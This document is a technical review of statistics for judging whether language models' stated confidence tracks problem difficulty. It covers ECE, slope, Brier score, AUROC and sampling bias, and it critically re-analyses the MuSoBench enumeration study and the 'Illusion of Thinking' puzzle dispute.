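This method uses the most compute of the five. Each problem needs at least 21 extra requests (seven rewrites, seven checks and seven answers), although each check returns only one word.

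Stability also isn't the probability of being right. If a model answers each version correctly with probability p, independently, and its wrong answers never coincide, the expected share of matching pairs is p². A model that is right 70% of the time would then have an expected stability of 49%. The score leaves out the answer to the original question. On one easy problem, Qwen3-8B had perfect stability because it chose the right option for all seven rewordings, but its answer to the original wording, the one that counted, was wrong.

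### Which event the number refers to

Confidence in a single answer usually means confidence that the answer is correct, but the question may still need to specify what counts as correct. In their lifespan test, Michael and colleagues asked how certain the model was that its guess was "within 5 year of the true value". Without that margin, a confidence of 35% in the answer 78 would have no clear meaning.

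When a model answers with a list, its confidence could refer to at least four things. Suppose a timetabling problem has 100 valid schedules, and a model lists ten of them and gives its confidence as 95%.

| What the number refers to | A question that fixes it | Truth for this list | Error if the model gives 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every listed item is valid | "What is the probability that every schedule you listed meets all the constraints?" | Yes | 5 points too low |
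| The list is complete | "What is the probability that your list contains every valid schedule?" | No | 95 points too high |
| Expected share found (recall) | "What percentage of all valid schedules do you expect your list to contain?" | 10% | 85 points too high |
| Expected share of listed items that are valid (precision) | "What percentage of the schedules you listed do you expect to be valid?" | 100% | 5 points too low |

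If the model has checked each schedule against the constraints, 95% is a well-founded confidence that the schedules are valid, but it is badly wrong as a confidence that the list is complete, since 90 schedules are missing. If the prompt doesn't specify which confidence it is asking for, the model may report confidence in validity while the researcher scores it against recall. The model would then appear 85 points overconfident even though its judgment was about right. Guan and colleagues score against recall, so what their results show depends on the wording of their prompt.

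The expected share of valid schedules generally differs from the chance that all of them are valid. If each of the ten schedules independently has a 95% chance of being valid, the expected share is 95%, but the chance that all ten are valid is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Asking only about completeness or recall leaves a loophole, because a model could answer the subset-sum puzzle by listing all 1,023 subsets. Its list would be complete and its recall 100%, but only five of the items, or 0.5%, would be valid. The questions in an enumeration test should therefore cover invalid items as well as missing ones.

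The two "expected share" questions ask the model to estimate its own score, and it can be more or less sure of that estimate. Michael and colleagues illustrate this distinction with a student who is convinced she failed an exam that she passed. She is too pessimistic about her score and too certain of her estimate. Similarly, a researcher could ask a model that expects to have found 10% of the schedules how likely it is that the true share is below 20%.

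When a method doesn't ask the model for a number, the method itself determines what the confidence refers to. The probability of a list's tokens is the chance that the model writes that exact list. Agreement between samples estimates the chance that another sample would match. If a model found the same two of five valid subsets every time, its agreement would be 100% but its recall would be 40%. Neither method measures whether the list is complete, but a yes/no check can if the question is "Does this list contain every valid solution?"

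### Which signals follow difficulty for other models

Bao and colleagues compared many of these methods on the same problems, but tested them against how hard each problem was for other models. They used eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and 500 problems from each of two competition mathematics datasets, HARP and E2H-AMC. When they tested one model's signals, they measured difficulty by the other seven models' failure rate, so that the tested model's own mistakes couldn't automatically create a correlation between its signals and difficulty.

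One check on the scale compared the whole panel's failure rates with difficulty ratings based on human data. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.535 on E2H-AMC and 0.354 on HARP. A second check split the panel into two groups of four. The groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.849 on E2H-AMC but only 0.519 on HARP, so measured difficulty on HARP depends heavily on the panel's membership.

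The table gives the average rank correlation between each signal and difficulty. Each signal is signed so that a higher correlation means the model looked less certain, or wrote more, on problems the other models failed.

| Signal | E2H-AMC, all problems | HARP, all problems | E2H-AMC, solved only | HARP, solved only | Both sets, failed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instability under rewording | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.550 | 0.423 | 0.179 |
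| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.476 | 0.398 | 0.138 |
| Solution length | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.588 | 0.481 | 0.211 |
| Token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.133 | 0.150 | 0.164 |

The "solved only" columns cover problems that the tested model got right. Its answers were still less stable on the ones that other models failed, so instability is related to difficulty even when the answer is correct. The correlations are much weaker among problems the model got wrong. That may be because most of those problems are hard, so their difficulty varies less.

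Solution length does about as well as instability and requires no extra requests. The comparison is not quite even, because the figures for instability and semantic entropy come from four models per set, while those for solution length and token entropy come from eight. Length also isn't a confidence, and some models are wordier than others. Token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, does worst. Bao and colleagues averaged it over the whole reply, including routine wording and formatting, which may have obscured the few tokens where more than one continuation was plausible.

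Their appendix also reports results from asking models directly, before they solved anything. The stated probability of success correlated with difficulty at 0.386 on HARP and 0.293 on E2H-AMC. When models instead chose one of five labels from "very sure" to "very unsure", the correlations were 0.291 and 0.338. The correlations were highest, at 0.466 and 0.390, when models rated the problem's difficulty "for a strong AI model" from 1 to 5.

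The wording of the questions may explain part of that difference, because a panel's failure rate is closer to a measure of how hard a problem is for a strong AI model than of the answering model's own chances. A model's strengths can differ from the panel's, so the low figures for stated confidence don't prove that the models misjudged themselves.

Beyond mathematics, the researchers tested three models on reading comprehension, logical deduction and general knowledge. Instability correlated with difficulty in all nine combinations of model and subject, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.48. Instability was less useful for deciding which problems to pass to a stronger model. When they sent GPT-5.5 the problems on which a smaller model was moderately stable, accuracy was 0.3 to 4.4 points higher than with the best alternative they tried, which in three of the four comparisons was choosing problems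 at random.

Like AUROC, a rank correlation depends only on the order of the numbers, so none of these results shows whether confidence falls by enough.

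## Statistics that separate calibration from persistent overconfidence

To test whether confidence falls enough, a researcher has to compare it with accuracy at each difficulty level. Suppose four models take a test with four levels of 100 problems each. From the easiest level to the hardest, all four models get 90%, 70%, 40% and 10% of the problems right. They differ only in their stated confidence, which is the same for every problem within a level. The table gives these invented confidences in percent, with the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) in brackets.

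| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Mean gap | Pooled ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all four | 90 | 70 | 40 | 10 | | | |
| Model A | 88 (−2) | 72 (+2) | 43 (+3) | 12 (+2) | +1.25 | 2.25 | 0.96 |
| Model B | 90 (0) | 90 (+20) | 90 (+50) | 90 (+80) | +37.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Model C | 95 (+5) | 90 (+20) | 80 (+40) | 70 (+60) | +31.25 | 31.25 | 0.32 |
| Model D | 52.5 (−37.5) | 52.5 (−17.5) | 52.5 (+12.5) | 52.5 (+42.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

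The pooled ECE groups answers that have the same confidence, regardless of difficulty level. All 400 of Model D's answers have a confidence of 52.5%, and 52.5% of them are correct, so its pooled ECE is zero.

The slope comes from a straight line fitted through the four levels, with accuracy on the horizontal axis and mean confidence on the vertical one:

slope = Σ (acc − mean acc)(conf − mean conf) / Σ (acc − mean acc)²

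For model C, the accuracies differ from their mean by 37.5, 17.5, −12.5 and −42.5 points, and the confidences differ from theirs by 11.25, 6.25, −3.75 and −13.75 points. The products of these paired differences add up to 1,162.5 and the squared accuracy differences to 3,675. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a slope of about 0.32, so C's confidence drops by about 3 points for every 10 points that its accuracy drops.

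### Reading the four models

Model B is persistently overconfident. Its confidence matches its accuracy on the easiest problems but is 80 percentage points too high on the hardest, so testing it only on the easiest problems would not reveal the overconfidence.

Model D has the best ECE of the four, but its confidence is the same at every difficulty level, like that of the earlier model that gave 70% on every problem. Its perfect score depends on the mix of problems. If the hardest level had 300 problems instead of 100, overall accuracy would be 38.3%, and the model would be 14 points overconfident.

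Subtracting 37.5 points from every confidence score turns model B into model D. ECE falls from 37.5 to zero, but the slope stays at zero. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes similar corrections in practice. They lower confidence on all questions alike, which reduces ECE because overall confidence moves closer to overall accuracy.

Model C's confidence falls at every level, so a plot of its confidence alone would look like good tracking, but it is still 60 points too high at the hardest level. Guan and colleagues' results show a similar contrast. They say that the falling confidence of long reasoning on harder problems indicates "proper calibration", but the ECE of their open reasoning models was still above 56 points. When accuracy falls from level to level, calibration at each level requires confidence to fall too, but a fall alone isn't enough.

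Slopes like C's also occur in real models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested a Qwen model on two sets of mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on the harder set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower. That is a slope of about 0.25, although with only two sets, other differences between them could have affected it.

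Michael and colleagues report the same relationship as the slope of overconfidence on difficulty. If difficulty is 1 minus accuracy, their slope equals 1 minus the slope in the table. On their lifespan questions, their slope averaged 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models, which corresponds to table slopes of roughly 0.83 and 0.27. The conversion is approximate because they measured difficulty by the best achievable score on each question, and the models scored slightly below that.

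### Limits of the slope

A slope of 1 doesn't establish calibration either. The earlier model whose confidence falls from 90% to 50% while its accuracy falls from 60% to 20% has a slope of 1 but is 30 points overconfident throughout. A test should therefore report the signed gaps along with the slope.

The slope is also reliable only when the levels differ clearly in accuracy. Suppose the true accuracies are 55%, 50%, 45% and 40%, with 20 problems at each level. The measured accuracy at each level then has a standard deviation of about 11 points from chance alone, nearly as large as the 15-point gap between the easiest and hardest levels. Random error on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line, so even a perfectly calibrated model would tend to get a slope far below 1. The accuracies in the table span 80 points, so with 20 problems per level, random error would flatten the slope by only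 about 6%.

### Calibration curves for each level

A signed gap near zero at every level can still hide large errors. Suppose a fifth model gives 80% confidence on half of the level 3 problems and 0% on the other half, but gets 40% of each half right. Its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 40%, so the gap is zero, even though its confidence is 40 points too high on one half and 40 points too low on the other.

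A calibration curve for the level exposes this, because it plots accuracy against confidence separately for the answers given 80% and those given 0%. The condition it checks is stricter than ordinary calibration:

P(answer correct | level = g, confidence = p) = p, for every level g and every p.

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) gives this condition for subgroups of any kind, such as groups of people. When the subgroups are difficulty levels, model D fails the condition at all four levels, although it passes the ordinary version.

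Calibration error can differ between groups for reasons other than the variable used to group the data. *Zuse* (2026), a decision model for European languages, has a low pooled calibration error, but the error for individual languages is as high as 0.067. Its developers attribute this largely to the mix of tasks in each language. For example, the grammar and quiz questions came from the Nordic languages. Comparisons between difficulty levels can mislead in the same way if the levels also contain different kinds of problems.

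### Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and a model gets its lowest expected score by stating its true chance of being right. At the hardest level, where that chance is 10%, stating 10% confidence gives an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, while C's 70% confidence gives 0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 0.7² = 0.45.

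If the answers in each group share the same confidence, the score splits exactly into two parts:

Brier = Σ (nₘ / n)(confₘ − accₘ)² + Σ (nₘ / n) accₘ(1 − accₘ)

The left-hand sum is the squared calibration error. The other sum, which Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) call a "sharpness" term in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, is small when the answers at each confidence level are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

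| | Brier score | Squared calibration error | Sharpness term | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within a level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1580 | 0.0005 | 0.1575 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.3900 | 0.1406 | 0.2494 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 0.2981 | 0.1406 | 0.1575 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| Model D | 0.2494 | 0 | 0.2494 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B and C have the same squared calibration error, so C has the better Brier score only because its confidence separates the difficulty levels and B's doesn't. But D scores better than C even though D's confidence doesn't track difficulty. The Brier score therefore can't show whether a model's confidence tracks difficulty unless calibration error and separation are reported separately.

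Brier scores for different difficulty levels aren't directly comparable either. A perfectly calibrated model that gave the same confidence for every problem in a level would score 0.09, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.09 from the easiest level to the hardest, because outcomes are least predictable when accuracy is near 50%. The squared gap between its confidence and accuracy would be zero at every level.

AUROC depends only on ranking, so it is identical for A and C, which rank the levels in the same order. Only A does well on both ECE and AUROC, which is a good reason to report both, as *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends. When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained their Qwen model with a reward for calibration, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise. A model moving from B's pattern towards D's would produce the same result.

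Within each level, all four models have an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, because their confidence is equal for right and wrong answers. The pooled AUROC of 0.84 for A and C therefore comes entirely from differences between levels. Model A's confidence separates hard problems from easy ones, but not right answers from wrong ones among equally hard problems. For a user who asks only hard questions, the pooled AUROC would greatly overstate how well A's confidence identifies wrong answers.

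When performance is measured by recall, a researcher can still average the squared difference between confidence and recall, but AUROC needs a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the model's list is complete.

Developers rarely publish these statistics. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. The review was intended as an illustration rather than a complete survey.

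### How grouping and small samples distort ECE

ECE can come out too low or too high, depending on how answers are grouped. Wide groups make it too low because overconfidence and underconfidence within a group cancel. Suppose a model gives 81% confidence on 50 answers and gets 91% of them right, then gives 89% confidence on another 50 and gets 79% right. Its confidence is off by 10 points on both sets. But if a single group covers 80% to 90%, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the measured error is zero.

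Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, grouping cannot raise the calibration error above its true value. For a model that classifies photographs, they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 groups, but with finer groups they found that the true error was at least twice as high.

Small samples, by contrast, inflate ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% confidence on ten answers. It won't always get exactly seven right, and ECE counts any deviation, up or down, as error. The average measured gap is 11 points with ten answers, 3.7 with a hundred, and 1.2 with a thousand, although the true gap is always zero.

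In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, each time sorting 200 answers into 15 groups. Its ECE was systematically well above zero. In another simulation, a test with fewer than 500 answers reliably detected only real calibration errors above 10 points, and detecting a 2-point error took more than 10,000 answers.

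Splitting a test by difficulty makes this bias worse. If 400 answers fall evenly into ten confidence groups, each group has 40 answers, but dividing them evenly among four difficulty levels leaves only ten per group at each level. A calibrated model would then have a higher ECE at each level than on the whole test, only because the groups are smaller. The signed gap for a level doesn't have this bias, since chance errors in opposite directions cancel on average, so it is safer to use when a level has only a hundred problems, as in MuSoBench.

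Some of the distortion is avoidable. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias when every group held the same number of answers than when every group covered an equally wide range of confidence. Equal-sized groups suit continuous scores better than stated confidence, because if a model gives exactly 95% on half its answers, those answers have to be split arbitrarily between groups. Giving each common number its own group is simpler and also stops errors at different confidences from cancelling.

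Researchers can also estimate the upward bias and subtract it. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) explains a correction by Kumar and colleagues. The correction draws new accuracies for each group from a normal distribution around the measured accuracy, then uses them to estimate how much chance adds to the ECE. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), corrected values can be slightly negative in small samples, which means that the measured error can't be distinguished from noise.

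### Intervals from resampling problems

Every number in the tables needs an interval, which resampling can provide. A program draws 100 problems at random from the 100 at each level, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the gaps, slope, Brier score and AUROC, and repeats the whole process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results for each statistic is its interval. To compare two models, the program should draw the same problems for both, so that an unusually easy draw helps both alike.

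The program should resample problems rather than individual answers. Suppose a model answers 20 problems 25 times each, always solving half of the problems and always failing the other half. Treating the 500 answers as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points for its accuracy. But the repeated runs add no information about other problems of the same difficulty, so the real sample size is 20 and the standard error is 11 points.

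Resampling measures noise without removing bias. An ECE that small groups have inflated will still be too high in the resampled tests.

### When the output limit lowers performance

Performance on harder problems can fall for reasons unrelated to reasoning. If a token limit leaves room for at most K solutions and a problem has s, then

recall ≤ K / s, whenever s is larger than K.

Suppose a reply can have up to 4,000 tokens and each timetable takes 40, so K is 100. A flawless solver could list every timetable for a problem with 50, but its recall could not exceed 50% for a problem with 200 timetables or 10% for one with 1,000. On a graph, its recall would seem to fall sharply as problems got harder.

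Longer reasoning can lower this ceiling. If a limit of 20,000 tokens covers both the reasoning and the answer, 16,000 tokens of reasoning leave room for 100 timetables, while 1,000 tokens leave room for 475.

When the limit cuts the list short, 95% confidence that the list is complete is still wrong, and the user is still missing solutions. But the error isn't evidence that the model searched badly, and a model can't allow for a limit it doesn't know about. Researchers should therefore state the limit in the prompt, report K/s for each level, and count the replies that hit the limit. The same checks apply to MuSoBench's token limit.

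A 2025 dispute shows how hard it can be to separate such limits from failures of reasoning. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) had reasoning models write out every move for puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. A single wrong move counted as failure. The models did well on small stacks, but their accuracy dropped to nearly zero at around eight or nine disks. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on reasoning.

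Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test measured how much the models could write. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit fits the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. He also quoted a model that cut its list short "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, nearly all the answers were correct, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

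The token limit can't explain the collapse, as Lawsen concedes, because writing out 255 moves takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. Models may have stopped early, but that would produce unfinished lists, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around move 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. The program test shows that the models can produce the procedure, but when Shojaee and colleagues supplied it in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same point. The evidence suggests that the models make real errors in carrying out long solutions to this puzzle, and that the token limit matters only for the largest stacks.

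Lawsen has the better case on another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the test counted every reply as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up study, also criticises the test for including unsolvable puzzles. Neither side measured confidence, but scoring unsolvable puzzles this way would invalidate a test of it. A model that said with 95% confidence that there was no solution would be right, but the test would score it as 95 points overconfident.

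### From the numbers to a verdict

Before judging a model's confidence, a researcher should check that the prompt specifies which event the confidence refers to, that every problem has a solution, and that the output limit leaves room for a complete answer. Performance must also drop from one difficulty level to the next by clearly more than the width of its uncertainty intervals. If it doesn't, the test can't show whether confidence tracks difficulty, and constant confidence may be correct.

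If performance does fall, the slope and the signed gaps together determine the verdict.

| Slope | Signed gaps | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near zero at every level | Calibrated across levels, if the curve within each level agrees | Model A |
| Near 1 | About equal at every level, but not zero | Responds correctly to difficulty, but is too high or too low throughout | Confidence of 90% to 50%, accuracy of 60% to 20% |
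| Clearly between 0 and 1 | Large and positive on hard problems | Falls with difficulty, but by too little | Model C |
| Near 0 | Large and positive on hard problems, with high confidence throughout | Persistent overconfidence | Model B |
| Near 0 | Negative on easy problems and positive on hard ones | Right on average, but doesn't respond to difficulty | Model D |
| Below 0 | Any | Moves in the wrong direction | Agreement between Llama's samples on MACE, with a slope of about −1.1 |

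The boundaries between these labels are not sharp. A model with a slope of 0.05 differs little from B, so any label should come with the slope and gaps. If the gaps in the third row are also negative on easy problems, the model shows a hard-easy effect, meaning it is underconfident on easy problems and overconfident on hard ones.

"Near zero" needs to be defined before the test begins, for example as a gap whose whole interval lies within 5 points of zero. At a level where the model gets half the problems right, a 95% interval extends about 10 points either way with 100 problems, and narrowing it to 5 points either way takes nearly 400. A test with 100 problems per level can easily show that C is overconfident on the hardest problems, but it is too small to show that A is calibrated to within 5 points.

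## The enumeration test: short and long reasoning on problems with many solutions

Guan and colleagues compared short and long reasoning using MuSoBench, their test of whether models can list every solution to a problem. They concluded that models with long reasoning lower their confidence appropriately on harder problems, while models with short reasoning stay confident as their lists get less complete. Their evidence on short reasoning is fairly strong, but their conclusion about long reasoning fits one of the three models they tested much better than the other two.

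### Generating the problems

The test has two kinds of problem, timetabling and subset-sum. In a timetabling problem, each course has a teacher, some permitted times and some permitted rooms, and the model has to list every schedule in which no teacher or room has two courses at once. The subset-sum problems are like the puzzle with the target of 62.

A program generates the timetabling problems by randomly choosing the number of courses, teachers, rooms and times, then drawing the permitted times and rooms for each course. It restricts some courses to a single room, which tightens the constraints. For subset-sum, it draws the numbers, picks a random subset and uses its sum as the target, so every puzzle has at least one solution. A backtracking search then finds all the solutions by building each candidate step by step and going back whenever the candidate breaks a constraint. The researchers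 also checked the solutions by hand.

The number of solutions determines a problem's level, and the program keeps generating problems until every level has 100. Timetabling has ten levels and subset-sum has seven, which makes 1,700 problems. Guan and colleagues give "1-50 solutions or 51-100 solutions" as examples of levels but don't list the other ranges.

But the levels differ in more than the number of solutions. Ten different positive whole numbers can have at most 40 subsets with the same sum (the numbers 1 to 10 reach 40, at a sum of 27). A puzzle with 51 to 100 solutions therefore needs at least eleven numbers, which means at least 2,047 subsets to search. Timetabling problems with more solutions probably also tend to have more courses or more permitted times. If a model does worse at a higher level, the longer problem or larger search may be part of the reason, along with the longer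 list of answers.

### Models and prompts

The researchers tested three pairs: Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its thinking mode off and on; DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which are also open; and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and its reasoning model o4-mini. The models date from 2024 or 2025, so the sizes of the gaps may differ for newer models.

The prompt tells the model to find all feasible solutions, write out each one and give the total. It forbids ellipses and stresses that listing the solutions matters more than counting them. Models with short reasoning also get the instruction "Think step by step before answering." (The prompt's sample output for subset-sum includes {1, 4, 4}, which could never be a valid answer because the numbers in each puzzle are all different. The prompt does warn that the samples only show the format.)

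After the model answers, a second prompt reads "Please rate your confidence in the proposed answer on a scale of 0-100." The researchers score this number against recall.

### The gap between confidence and recall

The models with short reasoning had an ECE above 78 points in every pair. On plots of recall against confidence, their replies cluster at high confidence and low recall. If such a model is overconfident throughout, its average recall must be below 22%, because confidence can't exceed 100%.

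Long reasoning lowered ECE by at least 18.28 percentage points in each pair (Guan and colleagues give the figure as a percentage, but presumably mean points). ECE fell to single digits for o4-mini but stayed above 56 points for the two open models.

To show whether confidence or recall had changed, the researchers drew an arrow for each problem from the short-reasoning result to the long-reasoning one. Most of the arrows point towards lower confidence and higher recall. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B had a recall of 9.99% and an ECE of 77.23 points on timetabling. If it was overconfident in every confidence group, its mean confidence was the sum of the two, or about 87%.

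If the reduction of at least 18.28 points applies to these same runs, ECE with thinking off was at least 95.5 points. Confidence would then have been between 95.5% and 100%, and recall between 0% and 4.5%. Thinking would have lowered confidence by 8 to 13 points and raised recall by 5 to 10 points. These changes are similar in size, and both are small compared with the 77-point gap that remained between confidence and recall.

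### Confidence from level to level

The researchers plotted recall and confidence at each timetabling level. They report that models with short reasoning stay confident while their recall drops sharply, and that models with long reasoning become less confident as complexity rises. This is their most direct evidence on whether confidence tracks difficulty, but they published no table of values for it, so the paper gives neither a slope nor the signed gap between confidence and recall at each level.

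The two versions of the paper also differ on which problems are hard. In their December 2025 preprint, Guan and colleagues associate greater complexity with a "much smaller" solution set, but in the version published in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, they associate it with a "bigger" one. The rest of the sentence is nearly the same, and the reported result is identical.

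Both versions cite *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) for the expectation that complexity should lower confidence. That paper judged the difficulty of multiple-choice science questions by school level and by the models' accuracy. Each question had one right answer, so the results can't show whether having more solutions makes a problem harder.

"Bigger" is the more likely meaning. The preprint's appendix calls the solution count "a practical indicator of the problem's combinatorial complexity", which makes most sense if the count rises with complexity. This meaning also fits the fall in recall, since a model that stops after a few solutions finds a smaller share of a longer list. On the other reading, recall would fall even though there were fewer solutions to find, which would need a different explanation.

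If harder levels do have more solutions, the output limit of 20,480 tokens, which the prompt doesn't mention, may account for part of the fall. The required format makes each timetable a small table with a row for every course. At perhaps 70 tokens for three courses, about 290 timetables would fit if the model did no reasoning. If each of the ten levels covered a range of 50 solution counts, problems at the top level would have 451 to 500 solutions, and even a flawless solver could list only about 60% of them. Using 10,000 tokens for reasoning would cut that to about 30%.

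Subset-sum is much less exposed to this problem. A subset takes perhaps 20 tokens to write, so about a thousand would fit within the limit. Qwen3-8B with thinking still found only 21.24% of the valid subsets, so the length of the written list can't be the main reason for its low recall there. But the thinking itself could have used up the limit.

### Testing "proper calibration"

For Qwen3-8B on timetabling, the "proper calibration" that Guan and colleagues see in long reasoning can't hold at most of the ten levels. Each level has the same number of problems, so if mean confidence was 87% and mean recall 10%, the gap between confidence and recall averages 77 points across the levels. No gap can exceed 100 points, so at most two levels could have had a gap of zero, and the gaps at the other eight would then average more than 96 points.

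The 87% is an upper estimate because it assumes that the model was overconfident in every confidence group. Groups where it was underconfident could have contributed at most 9.99 points to the ECE, since their underconfidence can't exceed their recall. Mean confidence was therefore at least 67%, so the model was overconfident by at least 57 points on average.

The description may be fair for o4-mini. Its ECE was below 10 points and, according to the researchers, its confidence fell with difficulty, as it should if it tracks difficulty well. A pooled ECE can still hide errors at individual difficulty levels, and finding them would require the results for each level.

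### What the confidence was about

The confidence prompt refers to "the proposed answer" and doesn't mention completeness, so a model's stated confidence could reflect only whether the items it listed are valid.

On subset-sum, the recall and ECE of Qwen3-8B with thinking imply a mean confidence of up to 89.6%. That is 68 points above its recall, but within 4 points of its precision, the share of listed subsets that were valid (85.98%). So if its confidence referred to the subsets it had listed, it was about right on average. On timetabling, only 54.88% of the schedules it listed were valid, so it would be about 32 points overconfident even if its confidence referred only to those schedules.

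The generous reading is debatable because the model was told to find every solution, so an incomplete list is a wrong answer. If the confidence number means the chance that the list is complete, comparing it with recall understates the overconfidence.

The appendix also defines an ECE scored against precision, which would have helped distinguish between these readings, but the paper's tables include only the recall version for MuSoBench.

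### Asking models to recheck

A model that was confident because it had stopped searching too early might find more solutions if someone asked it to look again. The researchers tested this with a prompt that told the model to recheck its answers and either leave them unchanged or write out a full new list. They calculated three rates:

- retention, the share of correct solutions on the first list that are also on the second
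- error correction, the share of wrong solutions on the first list that are missing from the second
- discovery, the number of correct solutions that appear only on the second list, divided by the number of valid solutions

Suppose a model's first list for the subset-sum puzzle is 14+48, 22+40 and 18+45. The last is wrong because it adds up to 63, not 62. The model's second list is 14+48 and 8+14+40. Retention is 50%, error correction is 100% and discovery is one in five, or 20%.

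The table gives each rate first for short reasoning and then for long reasoning.

| Pair and task | Retention, % | Error correction, % | Discovery, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, timetabling | 43.15 → 53.13 | 65.22 → 81.83 | 0.19 → 2.50 |
| Qwen, subset-sum | 14.89 → 75.65 | 15.63 → 93.93 | 0.20 → 0.49 |
| DeepSeek, timetabling | 6.77 → 47.56 | 98.86 → 97.51 | 0.01 → 0.86 |
| DeepSeek, subset-sum | 70.44 → 63.95 | 95.14 → 96.58 | 0.27 → 0.70 |
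| GPT, timetabling | 34.34 → 10.41 | 71.05 → 92.12 | 0.26 → 1.28 |
| GPT, subset-sum | 30.79 → 45.05 | 33.52 → 99.23 | 0.16 → 3.03 |

Guan and colleagues conclude that long reasoning makes models far better at correcting themselves and finding new solutions. Discovery was higher with long reasoning in all six comparisons, but it never exceeded about 3% of the valid solutions. Retention was lower with long reasoning in two comparisons, most clearly for o4-mini, which kept only a tenth of its correct timetables. DeepSeek-V3 removed at least 95% of its errors on both tasks, which contradicts the researchers' description of error correction with short reasoning as "extremely low".

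A high error-correction rate doesn't mean a model can tell right solutions from wrong ones, because a model that replaced its first list with an empty one would score 100%. DeepSeek-V3 came close to doing this on timetabling, where it dropped nearly all its errors along with 93% of its correct schedules and found almost nothing new. Retention is also undefined when the first list contains no correct solutions, which may have been common with recall so low. The researchers don't explain how they averaged those cases.

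Prompting Qwen3-8B with thinking to recheck its lists probably made them less complete. On timetabling, it started with a recall of 9.99%, kept about 53% of that and added 2.5 points, for a final recall of roughly 7.8%. The same calculation for subset-sum gives a drop from 21.2% to about 16.6%. These estimates are rough because multiplying averages ignores differences between problems.

### Temperature, reflection and a hint

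The researchers also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Their main experiments used a low setting of 0.2, and other settings hardly affected recall, confidence or ECE. This shows only that changing the temperature doesn't remove the overconfidence, though the researchers infer that it comes from the model's "intrinsic reasoning mechanism".

The researchers also stopped long chains after a fixed number of rounds of reflection by inserting the marker that ends a model's thinking, then recorded the answer. With more rounds, recall rose and confidence fell. This is better evidence about reasoning length than their finding that longer chains go with lower confidence, because they used the same model and controlled when it stopped. The earlier finding may partly reflect difficulty, since hard problems tend to produce longer chains.

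As the model kept reasoning, however, its lists became more complete while its confidence fell, so it was most confident when its lists were least complete. A calibrated model's confidence in its recall would have risen along with recall. The gap between confidence and recall narrowed because confidence had started so high that its fall brought it closer to actual recall. Confidence may have fallen because further reasoning helped the model detect that its lists were missing solutions.

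Models with short reasoning also improved in both precision and recall when the researchers added a hint after the first answer, "Wait, there may be other solutions." According to the main text, overconfidence also fell slightly, but according to the caption of an appendix figure, calibration improved only for timetabling, not for subset-sum. Because the hint implies that the model's list may be incomplete, any drop in confidence could partly be a response to the hint's wording rather than to a better search.

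### Pooling 32 attempts

The largest gain in recall came from running Qwen3-8B with thinking 32 times on each problem. Guan and colleagues used the 32 replies in two ways. In one, they kept only the reply with the median confidence. In the other, which they call voting, they pooled every distinct solution and weighted confidence by how often each solution appeared.

The last column of the table is a comparison that the researchers don't make. It gives the ECE the model would have on the same lists if it always stated 100% confidence. That ECE equals 100 minus the recall.

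| Task and method | Precision, % | Recall, % | ECE | ECE if confidence were always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetabling, one reply | 54.88 | 9.99 | 77.23 | 90.01 |
| Timetabling, median confidence | 59.10 | 19.81 | 81.13 | 80.19 |
| Timetabling, voting | 74.04 | 49.55 | 64.32 | 50.45 |
| Subset-sum, one reply | 85.98 | 21.24 | 68.31 | 78.76 |
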